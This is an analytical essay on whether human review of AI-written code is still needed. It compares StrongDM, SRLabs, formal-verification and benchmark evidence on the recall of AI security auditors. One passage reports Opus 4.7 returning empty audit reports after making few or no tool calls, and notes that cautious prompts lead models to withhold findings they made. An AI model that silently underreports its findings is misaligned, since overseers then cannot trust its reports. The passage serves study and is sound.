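StrongDM's team built working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and the login service Okta, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) found these imitations the most impressive part of a demonstration he saw in October 2025. He was also surprised that anyone would build security software from code that a model wrote and no person reviewed. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, which Willison notes would add about $20,000 a month for each engineer.

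A high satisfaction score does not rule out a security flaw. If every scenario for the shop has a customer opening her own invoice, the flawed page scores 100%. It loses points only if a scenario includes a customer who tries to open someone else's invoice. McCarthy's and Lopopolo's accounts are good evidence that a team can work this way, but neither gives a count of escaped vulnerabilities, so it is hard to judge how secure the results are.

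Joko, a shopping app whose more than six million users connect their bank accounts to it, has replaced people in a more limited way. Joko's *How We Used AI to Increase the Security Level of Our Code* describes replacing a yearly external security audit with an AI audit of all the company's services. Within about a day, the AI audit was finding problems that the external auditors had missed, and Joko estimates that it saves $150,000 a year. Joko also says that in some areas the tool does not replace a person.

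### A person must approve the code

SRLabs, a consultancy that audits code for its clients, sees people's time as the limit on security. It sets out its position in SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, an essay on StrongDM's methods, adds an argument about responsibility. Together they give this case:

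1. Finding a vulnerability improves security only after someone has confirmed it, judged how serious it is, fixed it and shipped the fix. People limit the pace of this work, and AI produces code and findings faster than they can check them.
2. Security flaws concentrate in code that decides who may do what, such as logins, permissions, quotas and payments. Whether that code is right depends on what the organisation intended.
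3. AI-written code often lacks an explanation of intent that some person stands behind, and AI reviewers struggle to infer the rules that a system must always obey.
4. When software fails, somebody has to be able to explain the failure and answer for it.

People must be responsible for the threat model, and a person who understands the change must approve any code that affects permissions, identity, payments or policy.

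SRLabs illustrates the first premise with a dispute about Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. On a security mailing list, Joe Malcolm pointed out that the three published examples did not appear to have CVEs, the standard identifiers for vulnerabilities. Fixes for two of the three had not yet appeared in a release. Another participant, Eli Schwartz, described a proposal to replace a function in the smart-card library OpenSC because automated tools kept reporting it. He read this as an attempt to reduce the number of reports rather than to fix something the maintainers considered dangerous.

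Monperrus starts from the same shortage of human time but would free people from routine review. SRLabs would instead protect their time by requiring evidence before a finding reaches them, such as a small program that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument that an attacker can reach the flawed code. SRLabs would also limit the number of findings per change and remove duplicates.

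The argument from context depends on the second and third premises. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, the report on Theori's scans, gives a good example. The coding agents usually got simple ownership checks right, such as stopping one user from editing another's post. But in a large application, a user who managed one message board could also edit a board they did not manage. To recognise this as a flaw, a reviewer has to know that managing one board should not give a user authority over another.

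For sensitive changes, SRLabs asks the team to write down the rules that the code must obey and to add at least one negative test, which checks that the code refuses something it shouldn't allow. It also wants a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output. For the invoice page, the rule would be that only the customer who placed an order can open its invoice. The developer agent's first version would have failed a negative test of that rule. But an agent given the rule could write and run that test itself. The argument from context is therefore a stronger reason for people to state the rules than to read every line.

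SRLabs' *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) reported that in the company's own audits, about 80% of AI findings were false and every AI tool missed most of the critical vulnerabilities its auditors found. The tools did find a handful of real problems, some of them severe, that the auditors had overlooked. The models of that time included OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now more than a year old. SRLabs, which sells human audits, did not publish the number of vulnerabilities involved. Even then, it expected that by 2026 a well-tuned model might fully replace a junior auditor on some standard tasks. In its later article, the company accepts that models can find severe flaws in mature code and leaves open whether AI will come to help with validation and repair, which would ease the bottleneck.

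The argument from accountability does not depend on how good the models are. The Stanford Law School essay asks whether the engineers, the model's provider or the company that sold the product should be liable if an access-management product fails because of an error that no person saw. Even if a vendor honestly tells a customer how it made the software, the customer may be unable to judge the answer, because no standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. Vendors also disclaim responsibility for unreviewed code in the same contract terms they used when people read every line.

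These are good reasons to make a named person responsible for a release. They justify reading each change only if doing so helps that person prevent or explain failures. A manager who approves a change without reading it can take the blame for it, but that doesn't make customers safer. The essay concedes that agent-written code may be better than human-written code, and that vendors could one day offer warranties tied to test results. The greater risk, according to the essay, is that people who stopped reading code years earlier won't be able to work out why a system failed or how to repair it.

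The harm a missed flaw can do also varies widely between products. Lopopolo defends quick merging by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This holds for a misaligned button in an internal app. But if the shop's invoice page leaks customers' addresses, a correction the next morning stops the leak without making the leaked addresses private again. A flaw in StrongDM's product could expose every system it controls access to.

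Andrew Wesie of Theori accepts part of the case for replacing reviewers. He told Help Net Security that teams have "no option except to use automated review tools" for line-by-line reading and security checks. He had earlier said in a Business Wire press release that manual reviews cannot scale across hundreds of millions of lines. But he wants people to drive the work on threat models, high-level architecture and product decisions, and he says that automation supplements human experts in security reviews. The tools must also raise few false alarms and produce patches that fix the root cause. Theori sells such a tool, so it benefits when teams automate line-by-line reading and security checks.

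A reply to Lopopolo on software developer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, takes a similar middle position. It recommends building harnesses to direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily to eliminate it.

Requiring approval does not guarantee that anyone reads the code. SRLabs cites a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis tools, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Those who want a person to approve the code therefore have to show that the person will examine it and find problems the agents missed.

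### Execution or proof should decide

The third view has two main branches. Some of its supporters want to attack the running program, and others want a mathematical proof that it obeys its rules. They share this argument:

1. A review ends in a judgement, and both people and models can accept code that merely looks right.
2. A run that breaks a rule shows that the code is wrong, and a valid proof shows that it obeys the rule. Neither result depends on who wrote or reviewed the code.
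3. AI is making it cheaper to write down the rules and check them.

Conclusion: code should ship when it passes checks against explicit rules, and people should concentrate on getting those rules right.

A working exploit and a failed attack are not equally informative, because claims that code is vulnerable and claims that it is safe have different logical forms:

- Vulnerable: for at least one input, the program breaks the rule.
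- Safe: for every input, the program obeys the rule.

A script that fetches another customer's invoice proves there is a flaw, whatever any reviewer thought of the code. If the script fails, that shows only that this particular attack did not work. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, compares a test to an experiment, which covers only the conditions someone has tried.

Trying every input is rarely possible. At a million attempts per second, testing every input to a program that takes a single 64-bit number would take about 585,000 years. If a million random inputs cause no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn the same way would cause one. Random testing can therefore miss a rare input that an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random, could find and use.

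A successful exploit proves a flaw only if it runs against the real code and its result breaks a rule the owner intends the program to follow. Cloudflare rejects exploits that work only after an agent has edited the source, because they don't meet the first condition.

The term "proof of concept" can also overstate how thoroughly findings were verified. Xint's report calls Theori's 434 findings "POC-verified", but its caveats state that Theori based its verdicts on evidence in the code and did not run the findings as live exploits. The report also says that 85% of 513 distinct findings survived verification, while the caveats put the share removed at about 4%.

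### Testing an auditor's assumptions

When an auditor declares code safe, it usually leaves nothing that a program could test. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes how CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, makes these judgements testable. Whenever the agent judges a piece of code secure, it must write down the condition on which that judgement depends. The system inserts the condition into the program as an assertion, which raises an alarm if the condition is false. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes it false. If the fuzzer finds one, either the code has a bug or the agent's assumption was wrong, and the agent investigates which.

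The essay explains a flaw in Little CMS, a colour-management library. Before converting an image, the library checks that its pixel format matches the expected colour space. For most formats, a match means the number of colour channels is also right. But one wildcard format passes the check without the channels being compared, so an attacker can supply a file that specifies 13 channels where the library expects one. Nothing fails at that point, but a function in another file later reads 13 values from a space meant for a single four-byte pixel, and so reads memory it should not.

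An agent that reads the check can easily conclude that it works. An ordinary fuzzer is unlikely to reach the crash, because it gets no feedback for producing the channel-count mismatch that comes first. CODE-AUGUR's assertion requires the two channel counts to be equal, so the fuzzer can measure how close each input comes to breaking that condition and focus on the closest ones.

On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other leading agent systems. It also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers have fixed or confirmed. The benchmark comparison is with other tools rather than a full list of the vulnerabilities, so it does not show what share of them CODE-AUGUR finds.

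Assertions also stay in the code after the audit, so they can expose incomplete repairs. In GPSD, a program that handles satellite-positioning data, CODE-AUGUR inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of the array that stores them. After a memory error was found, the maintainers limited a loop in one function, and the usual memory-error detectors stopped reporting a problem. The assertion checking the number of satellites still failed, because about ten other parts of the program copied unchecked values into the same variable. Over the next four months, it repeatedly caught further errors as the maintainers revised their repairs.

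The essay concedes that if a model misunderstands the code, its assertions will contain the same mistake. The system can also waste money repeatedly rewriting a faulty assertion, and an error in the threat model can misdirect the whole search. Most of the assertions are simple local conditions, such as limits on a number, and they do not add up to a guarantee about the whole system. The essay therefore has a human expert define the threat model and the scope of the search, and leaves line-by-line inspection to the machines.

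### What a proof covers and leaves uncovered

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Someone writes a formal specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and then proves mathematically that the code satisfies it for every input, which testing cannot do. The talk *Provably Safe AI* uses "vericoding" to mean that a person writes the specification and an AI system writes the code and the proof.

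In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann argues that AI-written code saves people little time overall if they carefully review it by hand. If the AI also proves that the code is correct, they can use it without reading it. They do not have to trust the AI either, because a separate program checks the proof and rejects any invalid step.

That checker has to be correct, so its makers keep it small. Lean (2026), a presentation on the Lean proof assistant, describes several independent versions of the checker, written in different programming languages. If two versions disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. A team that relies on such a proof can therefore trust a small, cross-checked program instead of a large model whose reasoning the team cannot inspect.

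In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, complains that hardly anyone verifies the code that AI now produces. He gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It can build a working Linux system, but AI could not yet prove the compiler correct.

A proof shows that code matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Suppose the shop's team writes this one for the invoice page:

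Specification A: for every logged-in customer c and every invoice i, if c requests i, the page shows i.

The flawed version satisfies it perfectly, so a proof would succeed and customers could still read each other's invoices. The repaired version would fail, because it refuses some requests that Specification A says it must grant. The team needed a different rule:

Specification B: for every logged-in customer c and every invoice i, the page shows i to c only if i belongs to c.

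A proof checker cannot determine which of the two specifications the team meant. A person who read only the specification might well notice the mistake in A, and would have far less to read than a whole application, but would still be doing a review. Specification B is also incomplete, because a page that refused everybody would satisfy it.

A proof may also hold only under conditions that the plain-language requirement leaves out. AI Engineer (2026) describes a project in which AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean in about a week. The requirement was that decompressing compressed data should return the original:

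decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem guarantees this only for data smaller than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes). The equation also doesn't cover input that the compressor did not produce. An attacker can send arbitrary bytes to a decompressor, so a security team would need another theorem about how the decompressor handles them.

The Imperial College London essay points out that a proved component still receives data from unverified databases, file parsers and networks. Even if the shop proves that its invoice page meets Specification B, the page will show an invoice to the wrong person if the login system mistakes one customer for another.

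Cost has kept proofs rare. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the verification company Galois, says that proofs can eliminate entire classes of vulnerability, but that they are extremely difficult to construct, even for experts, and quickly become prohibitively expensive. Kleppmann argues that models may soon write the proofs without human help. The zlib project supports him in one case, though its requirement was unusually clear. By contrast, much of a shop's website consists of rules about discounts, refunds and permissions that nobody has written down precisely.

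### The questions that divide the three views

All three views leave the goals and rules of a system to people. Even StrongDM, which forbids human review, has people define the intent and the constraints. The dispute is over whether a person must also read the changes, and the security side of it comes down to a comparison of costs. Reading a change is worth the trouble when

p × (1 − r × f) × h × L > c

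Here p is the chance that the change contains a vulnerability, and r is the auditor's recall. The developer agent actually removes a share f of the reported vulnerabilities, so a share 1 − r × f of all vulnerabilities remains. A human reviewer catches a share h of those. L is the average loss from an escaped vulnerability, and c is the cost of the review.

In an invented example, a routine change has a 1% chance of containing a vulnerability. The auditor finds 80% of vulnerabilities and 90% of the fixes work, so 28% of vulnerabilities remain. If a human reviewer catches a quarter of those and an escaped vulnerability costs $50,000, the review is worth $35 on average. If the review takes half an hour of an engineer's time and costs $50, Monperrus would be right to skip it. For a change to customer permissions, the chance might be 5% and the loss $500,000. The same review would then be worth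 $1,750, well above its cost, as SRLabs would expect. But if the reviewer caught only one in 200 of the remaining vulnerabilities, it would again be worth only $35.

The answer therefore depends on five questions:

1. How high is recall? The higher it is, the less there is for a person to find. A figure from easy or well-known bugs will make human review look less useful than it is.
2. Do different reviewers miss the same vulnerabilities? Two auditors with 80% recall would together find 96% if their misses were unrelated, but still only 80% if they were identical. Monperrus's plan to use several agents depends on the answer.
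3. Do the fixes hold? A correct finding does little good if the developer agent blocks one attack and leaves the flaw open to others, as the maintainers of GPSD did with their first repair.
4. Do people do better? What matters is how many of the vulnerabilities that remain after the agents have finished a reviewer catches under ordinary working conditions. A high score on code that no agent has audited would not settle this.
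5. How much remaining risk is acceptable? Measurements can estimate how many vulnerabilities will escape and what they might cost. Whether a shop may run that risk with its customers' data is a decision for the people who will have to answer for it.

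## How many vulnerabilities auditors find in a code change

Two studies measure what share of vulnerabilities auditors find in single code changes. Yang and colleagues gave eight models 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into large open-source projects, and the best model found 78.1% of the flaws. At Airbnb, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri ran three older models on 40 changes to the company's private code, and the best found 52.5%. When the models missed a flaw in the open-source changes, they mostly reported on the right file but gave the wrong cause, while at Airbnb they mostly reported nothing.

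### Building and checking the 265 cases

SecPRBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, covers nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including the Firefox browser, the JavaScript engine V8, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. The researchers started with more than 7,000 records of security problems, narrowed them to 768 candidates and kept 265, all of which the projects fixed between January 2025 and June 2026. The median change touches four files and 173 lines, and none exceeds 30 files or 2,000 lines.

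An agent running mainly on Claude Sonnet 5 described each flaw and traced it to the change that introduced it. Such tracing often picks the wrong change, so the researchers checked each result by running an exploit on the code before the change, after it and after the repair. Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases.

People judged the other 48 cases, often because running an exploit could not settle them. In one Firefox case, one thread could rewrite a piece of text while another was reading it, and the memory-error detector did not detect it. Seven of the cases are failed repairs rather than new flaws. In SQLite, for example, a repair checked for 30 bytes of data where the program needed 46.

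Each auditor received the diff, the message describing the change and the whole repository, and had an hour to finish. The auditors had no internet access or Git history, either of which might have led them to the published fix. The three GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, and the other five ran in Claude Code.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, was also the judge. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with it in all 25 cases where a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had reached the same verdict, and in 21 of 25 where the two judges differed. Across all of Opus 5.5's reports, Opus 5.5 counted only one more detection than Sonnet 4.6 did, so bias towards its own reports is unlikely to explain its high score, although both judges come from Anthropic.

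### Recall by model

| Model | Flaws found, out of 265 | Recall | Flaw in the first finding | Empty reports | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 46.4–55.5% | 5 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 44.9–57.0% | 14 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 49.8–58.1% | 1 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 47.2–55.1% | 6 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 41.1–47.9% | 8 | $0.83 |
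| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 43.8–46.4% | 41 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 42.6–46.4% | 42 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 20.4–26.8% | 53 | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four are not statistically significant. Each model reviewed each change only once, and with 265 cases, sampling error alone is about five points either way for the leaders. More expensive models did not reliably have higher recall. GPT-6 luna found almost as many flaws as GPT-5.6 sol at two cents a review instead of 74, and Opus 5.5 matched GLM 5.3 at less than a tenth of the cost.

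The column for the first finding gives a range because it was not always clear from the judge's explanation which finding was credited. Even with the best models, a person who read only the first finding would see the known flaw in about half of the changes. A developer agent that worked through the whole report from the same models would see about three-quarters of the known flaws.

The models differ mostly on the harder flaws. Every model except MiniMax M3 found at least 90% of the flaws that at least six of the other seven models found. Of the flaws that only one to three of the others found, the top four models found between 48% and 57%, while Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna found between 10% and 19%. Seven of the eight models would therefore have scored nearly the same on a test made of easy flaws.

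A newer model can close much of this gap. With the same harness and reasoning effort, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Its recall was 34 points higher on integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space that stores it, and 24 points higher on logic errors.

Some of the models may have learned about these vulnerabilities in training, since the fixes and security advisories are public. Yang and colleagues checked for this by comparing recall on flaws fixed before and after each model's training cutoff, adjusting for project and type of bug. Recall was between 6 and 10 points lower on the later fixes for four of the five models they could test, and about 3 points higher for GPT-6 sol. None of these differences was statistically clear. The comparison can't show how much memory contributed for three of the four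 leading models. Grok 4.6 and Opus 5.5 have training data that runs to June 2026, so the set contains no later fixes to test them on, and GLM 5.3 has no published cutoff.

### Which flaws the auditors miss

Recall also depends on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Cases | Average recall of the eight models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 125 | 73.1% | 40.0–85.6% |
| Integer overflow | 44 | 62.8% | 45.5–84.1% |
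| Logic error | 86 | 51.5% | 18.6–69.8% |
| Concurrency | 10 | 43.8% | 0–60.0% |

Logic errors are the flaws most like the shop's missing ownership check, and the auditors found only about half of them. About a third of the logic errors are in V8, the project with the lowest average recall, 45.2%. Even outside V8, every model did worse on logic errors than on memory-safety flaws, by 4 to 22 points. The ten concurrency flaws, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, are too few to support a general conclusion.

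Flaws that span several files are also harder to find. The researchers listed the files a reader would need to understand each flaw. The auditors found 69.6% of the flaws that needed one file and 38.5% of those that needed five or more. The difficulty of reviewing large changes does not account for the whole drop, because recall still fell from 59.0% to 38.6% among changes that touched six or more files.

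### Right file, wrong cause

The eight models missed a known flaw 779 times. In 68% of those misses, the auditor reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. In another 22%, it opened such a file and reported nothing. In 9%, it reported problems only in other files, and in fewer than 2%, it opened none of the relevant files. That last figure is weak evidence of the auditors' skill at searching, because the diff nearly always contained a relevant file.

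One of the changes was to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A WebAssembly module keeps references to functions in tables. It can define its own tables or import them from another module. Wasmtime uses one numbering for all of the module's tables and another for only those the module defines.

Suppose a module imports one table and defines two:

| Table | Number among all tables | Number among defined tables |
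|---|---|---|
| Imported table | 0 | none |
| First defined table | 1 | 0 |
| Second defined table | 2 | 1 |

The change made the function that fills a table expect a number from the last column. One of its callers, in a file the change did not modify, still passed a number from the middle column. In this simplified example, a request to fill the imported table passes 0, which the function interprets as the module's first defined table, so it writes to the wrong table.

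Auditors received credit if they connected the mismatch between the two numberings to the use of the wrong table. They received no credit for warning that the number might be out of bounds, even if they pointed to the correct call. A developer agent that received this warning would probably add a check that the table exists. Table 0 does exist, so the check would pass and the program would still write to the wrong place. The auditors that described the dangling path in curl as a leak made the same kind of mistake.

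Scoring by location, which counts every finding in a relevant file as a detection, would have hidden nearly all of this. Average recall would have risen from 63% to about 88%. Yang and colleagues also had the auditors review each change with the repair included. This scoring would have credited the auditors with finding the flaw in 75% of those reviews, although it was no longer there.

A few of the credited reports also contained mistakes. In another curl case, a program could clear the Referer setting, which tells a website what page a visitor came from, but curl kept the old value and could send it again. One auditor correctly reported that curl failed to clear the value, but described the result as a dangling pointer and cited a different part of the code. The judge gave the report credit, and the researchers agreed. A developer agent would still have had to work out which part of the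 report was correct.

The researchers did not recheck the judge's verdicts on these misdiagnoses, but they report one sign that the auditors understood the flaws they were credited with finding. When an auditor's only finding on a vulnerable change earned credit, it reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time. When the judge rejected that one finding, the figure was 16%.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, the gap between noticing a problem and identifying its cause was especially wide for missing checks. Of 14 changes that lacked a necessary check, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked nine but identified the missing check in only three. It identified none of the seven flaws whose evidence lay outside the files the change touched, compared with 16 of the other 24.

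Chen and colleagues' own reviewer, PRGuard, collects related code before proposing a flaw, such as similar functions that do have the check. Running on a DeepSeek model, it identified nine of the 14. The comparison somewhat favours PRGuard, because 12 of the 31 cases in the full test were flaws that PRGuard had discovered.

Auditors notice a deleted check much more easily than one that nobody wrote. In 37 of Chen and colleagues' cases, the diff removed a protection, and PRGuard identified all 37 flaws with each of the two models they tried. In seven others, the change was a security fix that left out one necessary protection, and PRGuard identified three of those flaws with each model. The shop's invoice page resembles these seven cases because its diff contains no deleted line to alert the auditor.

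### Two security harnesses, two opposite effects

Codex and Claude Code are general-purpose coding tools. Yang and colleagues also tried two harnesses built for security work, OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Defending Code, and kept the model and its reasoning effort the same in each comparison:

| | GPT-5.6 sol in Codex | GPT-5.6 sol in Codex Security | Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Opus 5.5 in Defending Code |
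|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 265 | 265 | 260 | 260 |
| Recall | 55.8% | 47.5% | 73.8% | 81.5% |
| Findings per review | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Cost per review | $0.74 (mean) | $3.74 (mean) | $0.35 (median) | $3.65 (median) |

Codex Security's recall was 8.3 points lower than plain Codex's, and it cost five times as much. It missed 31 flaws that the same model had found in plain Codex, and found nine that plain Codex had missed. For 21 of the 31, it returned an empty report. It ran with multi-agent delegation turned off, and its rules limited the review to the diff and the code directly supporting it, so another configuration might do better.

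Defending Code raised recall by 7.7 points. It found 31 flaws that Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code missed, and missed 11 that Opus found. It was also the only auditor to find all ten concurrency flaws; no model in a general-purpose harness found more than six. It failed to complete five cases, and counting those as misses would put its recall at 80.0%.

The improvement seems to come from reporting more findings, since the known flaw was no more likely to be listed first. Defending Code also reported 6.2 findings per review on versions where that flaw had been repaired, so a developer agent would still have plenty to sort through.

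Whether the extra recall is worth the money depends on how often changes are vulnerable. At median prices, Defending Code costs $3.30 more per review. In a test where every change is vulnerable, that comes to about $43 for each additional flaw found. If only 1% of a team's changes are vulnerable, it comes to about $4,300:

$3.30 / (0.01 × 0.077) ≈ $4,300

That is still far below the $50,000 loss in the earlier example, but it leaves out the cost of dealing with the additional findings.

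### Airbnb's changes and repository snapshots

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as auditors on one company's flaws, which may depend on internal libraries and access rules that no public benchmark contains. One task was to review a change that had introduced a vulnerability, and the other was to audit a snapshot of a repository taken just before the fix.

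To find the 40 code changes, the researchers had an AI tool propose the change most likely to have introduced each known flaw, and one of them confirmed it by hand. They excluded flaws that took several changes to create. For example, one team might add vulnerable code behind a switch that is off, and another might turn the switch on months later. An auditor that reviews changes one at a time could easily miss such a flaw, so the exclusion probably makes the test easier than real work.

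The 49 snapshots did not require finding the original change. The auditor could read the whole repository and began with a list of modified files. If the fix had changed those files, the list considerably narrowed the search, and the results are weaker evidence of how well the auditor would do on a whole codebase without guidance.

For changes, the auditors worked from the prompt that Airbnb uses in production. They could read files, list directories and search for file names, but they could not run code. The table gives recall with 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of values reasonably consistent with so few cases:

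| Model | 40 code changes | 49 snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

After correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on code changes remained significant. GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet 4.6 is particularly uncertain because the judge, also GPT-5.5, returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's 40 reports, and those did not count as detections. If all seven had been correct, Sonnet would have reached 50%.

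All these figures are lower than the best on SecPRBench, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Airbnb's code is private, its auditors had fewer tools, and its models are older. Current models might well do better on Airbnb's cases, given how much GPT-6 sol improved on GPT-5.6 sol.

### An attempt to improve the prompts

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri then tried to raise recall by rewriting the prompts. They gave GPT-5.5 the current prompt, the records of what the auditor had done in the cases it missed, and the tickets describing the missed flaws. GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the prompt, and the auditors ran again on the same cases:

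| Model | Code changes, before and after | Snapshots, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% → 57.5% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 71.4% → 69.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% → 17.5% | 36.7% → 44.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With the rewritten prompt, GPT-5.5 found two more of the 40 flaws in the code changes, and another run with the original prompt could have produced the same result. Even a larger gain would have been hard to interpret, because the model that rewrote the prompt had been given the answers to the cases it was failing. The researchers had no separate cases for testing the new prompts, so they stopped after one round to limit overfitting.

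### Auditors that reported nothing

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also read the records of what each auditor did and found that Opus 4.7 often did very little. In 21 of the 31 code changes they counted as missed by Opus 4.7, it made fewer than five tool calls. In 12 of all 40 changes, it made none and returned an empty report after seeing only the diff. This happened mostly with small changes, such as an altered parameter, a new feature switch or an edit to a configuration file. At Airbnb, changes like these were among those that most often introduced authorisation flaws without any visible sign.

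The snapshot task required a longer search, and all three models roughly doubled their tool calls. The share of misses in which the model made fewer than five calls fell from as much as 68% to 7% or less. Opus 4.7's recall rose from 17.5% to 36.7%. The model could evidently find more flaws than it did when reviewing changes, although the prompt, starting information and cases also differed between the two tasks.

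Sonnet 4.6 made far more tool calls, an average of 25 per change, but it too usually reported nothing. When they missed a vulnerability, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 returned an empty report 74% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 90%. On SecPRBench, only 22% of misses were empty reports.

In some of these cases, Sonnet noticed the relevant code but missed the danger because it assumed that a permission check on a neighbouring function also covered the function under review. In another case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both read code that skipped an authorisation check. Sonnet called it an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in.

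In all three snapshots that contained an unsafe use of SnakeYAML, GPT-5.5 opened the file with the flaw and reported nothing. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found the flaw by searching for likely file names and then reading the files. SnakeYAML is a Java library that reads YAML, a text format common in configuration files. Its default settings let the text specify which kinds of Java object the program creates, so an attacker who supplies the text can make the program create an object that runs the attacker's code. The danger has been public since 2022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and the usual remedy is a setting that restricts the permitted types.

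All three models consistently missed some kinds of flaw. They overlooked errors in business rules and ways to exhaust a server's resources. They did not recognise outdated libraries with published vulnerabilities, because doing so would have required a list of those vulnerabilities. They could not tell which fields in a response were only for internal use, because that information was not in the code. They also lost track of an attacker's data when it passed through several services before reaching a dangerous operation.

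### How a cautious prompt produces silence

Airbnb's prompt for code changes discouraged doubtful findings. It told the auditor to report only problems that the change had introduced, to leave out listed categories of finding, and to prefer missing a theoretical issue to creating noise. Like the prompt for snapshots, it also excluded any finding with a confidence below 0.7. Such rules are reasonable because programmers soon ignore a tool that keeps reporting problems in code they did not write.

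An invented example shows what the rules can cost. Suppose the shop's auditor reviews 20 vulnerable changes and works out the correct flaw in 16 of them. It also has 24 false suspicions:

| | Confidence of 0.7 or more | Confidence below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suspicions | 10 | 6 |
| False suspicions | 4 | 20 |

If the auditor reports every finding, its recall is 80% (16 of 20) and its precision is 40% (16 of 40). If it drops findings scored below 0.7, precision rises to 71% (10 of 14), but recall falls to 50% (10 of 20). The auditor had found six of the ten flaws missing from this shorter report.

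The invoice flaw could easily be one of the six. The auditor sees that the function does not check who owns the invoice, but another part of the website might check this before the function runs. Unless the auditor can rule that out, its confidence may stay below 0.7. Missing checks are hard to prove, so a strict threshold is likely to remove many such findings.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri consider the prompt the most plausible explanation for the empty reports, but they did not run the same task with and without the cautious instructions. The prompt also may not explain the case where Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening a file, since the model may not have had any suspected vulnerabilities to leave out.

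Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the same effect in a later model. Given instructions such as "be conservative", the model may investigate just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but not report those it considers too minor. Measured recall can therefore fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. CodeRabbit saw a similar drop when it tried Opus 4.8 in its product, from 35 critical findings to 29. Its working explanation was that the model followed conservative prompts literally. Neither company reports a controlled test, and both discuss bugs in general, not just vulnerabilities.

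Anthropic recommends asking the auditor to report every issue, including uncertain ones, with a confidence level for each, and filtering them at a later stage. Yang and colleagues did much the same on SecPRBench, where they told the five models in Claude Code to report every plausible failure, even without a complete exploit, and to keep looking after each finding. They gave the three GPT models a different prompt that limited findings to the changed files, which may be one reason two of them returned more than 40 empty reports each.

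Later filtering helps only if the validator judges uncertain findings well. VulTrial's debate, for example, cut Creed's 39 detections to 18. But if the auditor reports uncertain findings instead of leaving them out, a validator can look for the missing evidence, and the team can inspect any findings the validator rejects.

An auditor can miss a vulnerability by misdiagnosing it or by reporting nothing, and the two kinds of miss need different remedies. A wrong diagnosis still directs attention to the right file, and a validator that tests the claim may find the real cause, but an empty report looks the same as the report on a safe change. Training auditors to abstain when unsure, as Monperrus proposes, would replace some empty reports with requests for another look. It would not help when the auditor is wrongly confident that the code is safe.

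### Precision and unlisted flaws

Asking for more findings can also produce more false ones, and neither study measured how many. Yang and colleagues tested auditors only on changes that contained a known flaw and on repaired versions of those changes. The repaired versions might contain other flaws, so the researchers could not calculate how many findings were false. Chen and colleagues found that PRGuard wrongly blocked five of 50 repaired changes when it ran on GPT-5.5 and four when it ran on DeepSeek. These counts are only a partial check, because a report can contain false findings without blocking the change.

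In CodeRabbit's tests on general bugs, GPT-5.6 sol caught 69.7% of the known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. If a security auditor had the same precision, a developer agent would receive about two useless findings for every useful one. Each useless finding might lead it to change correct code.

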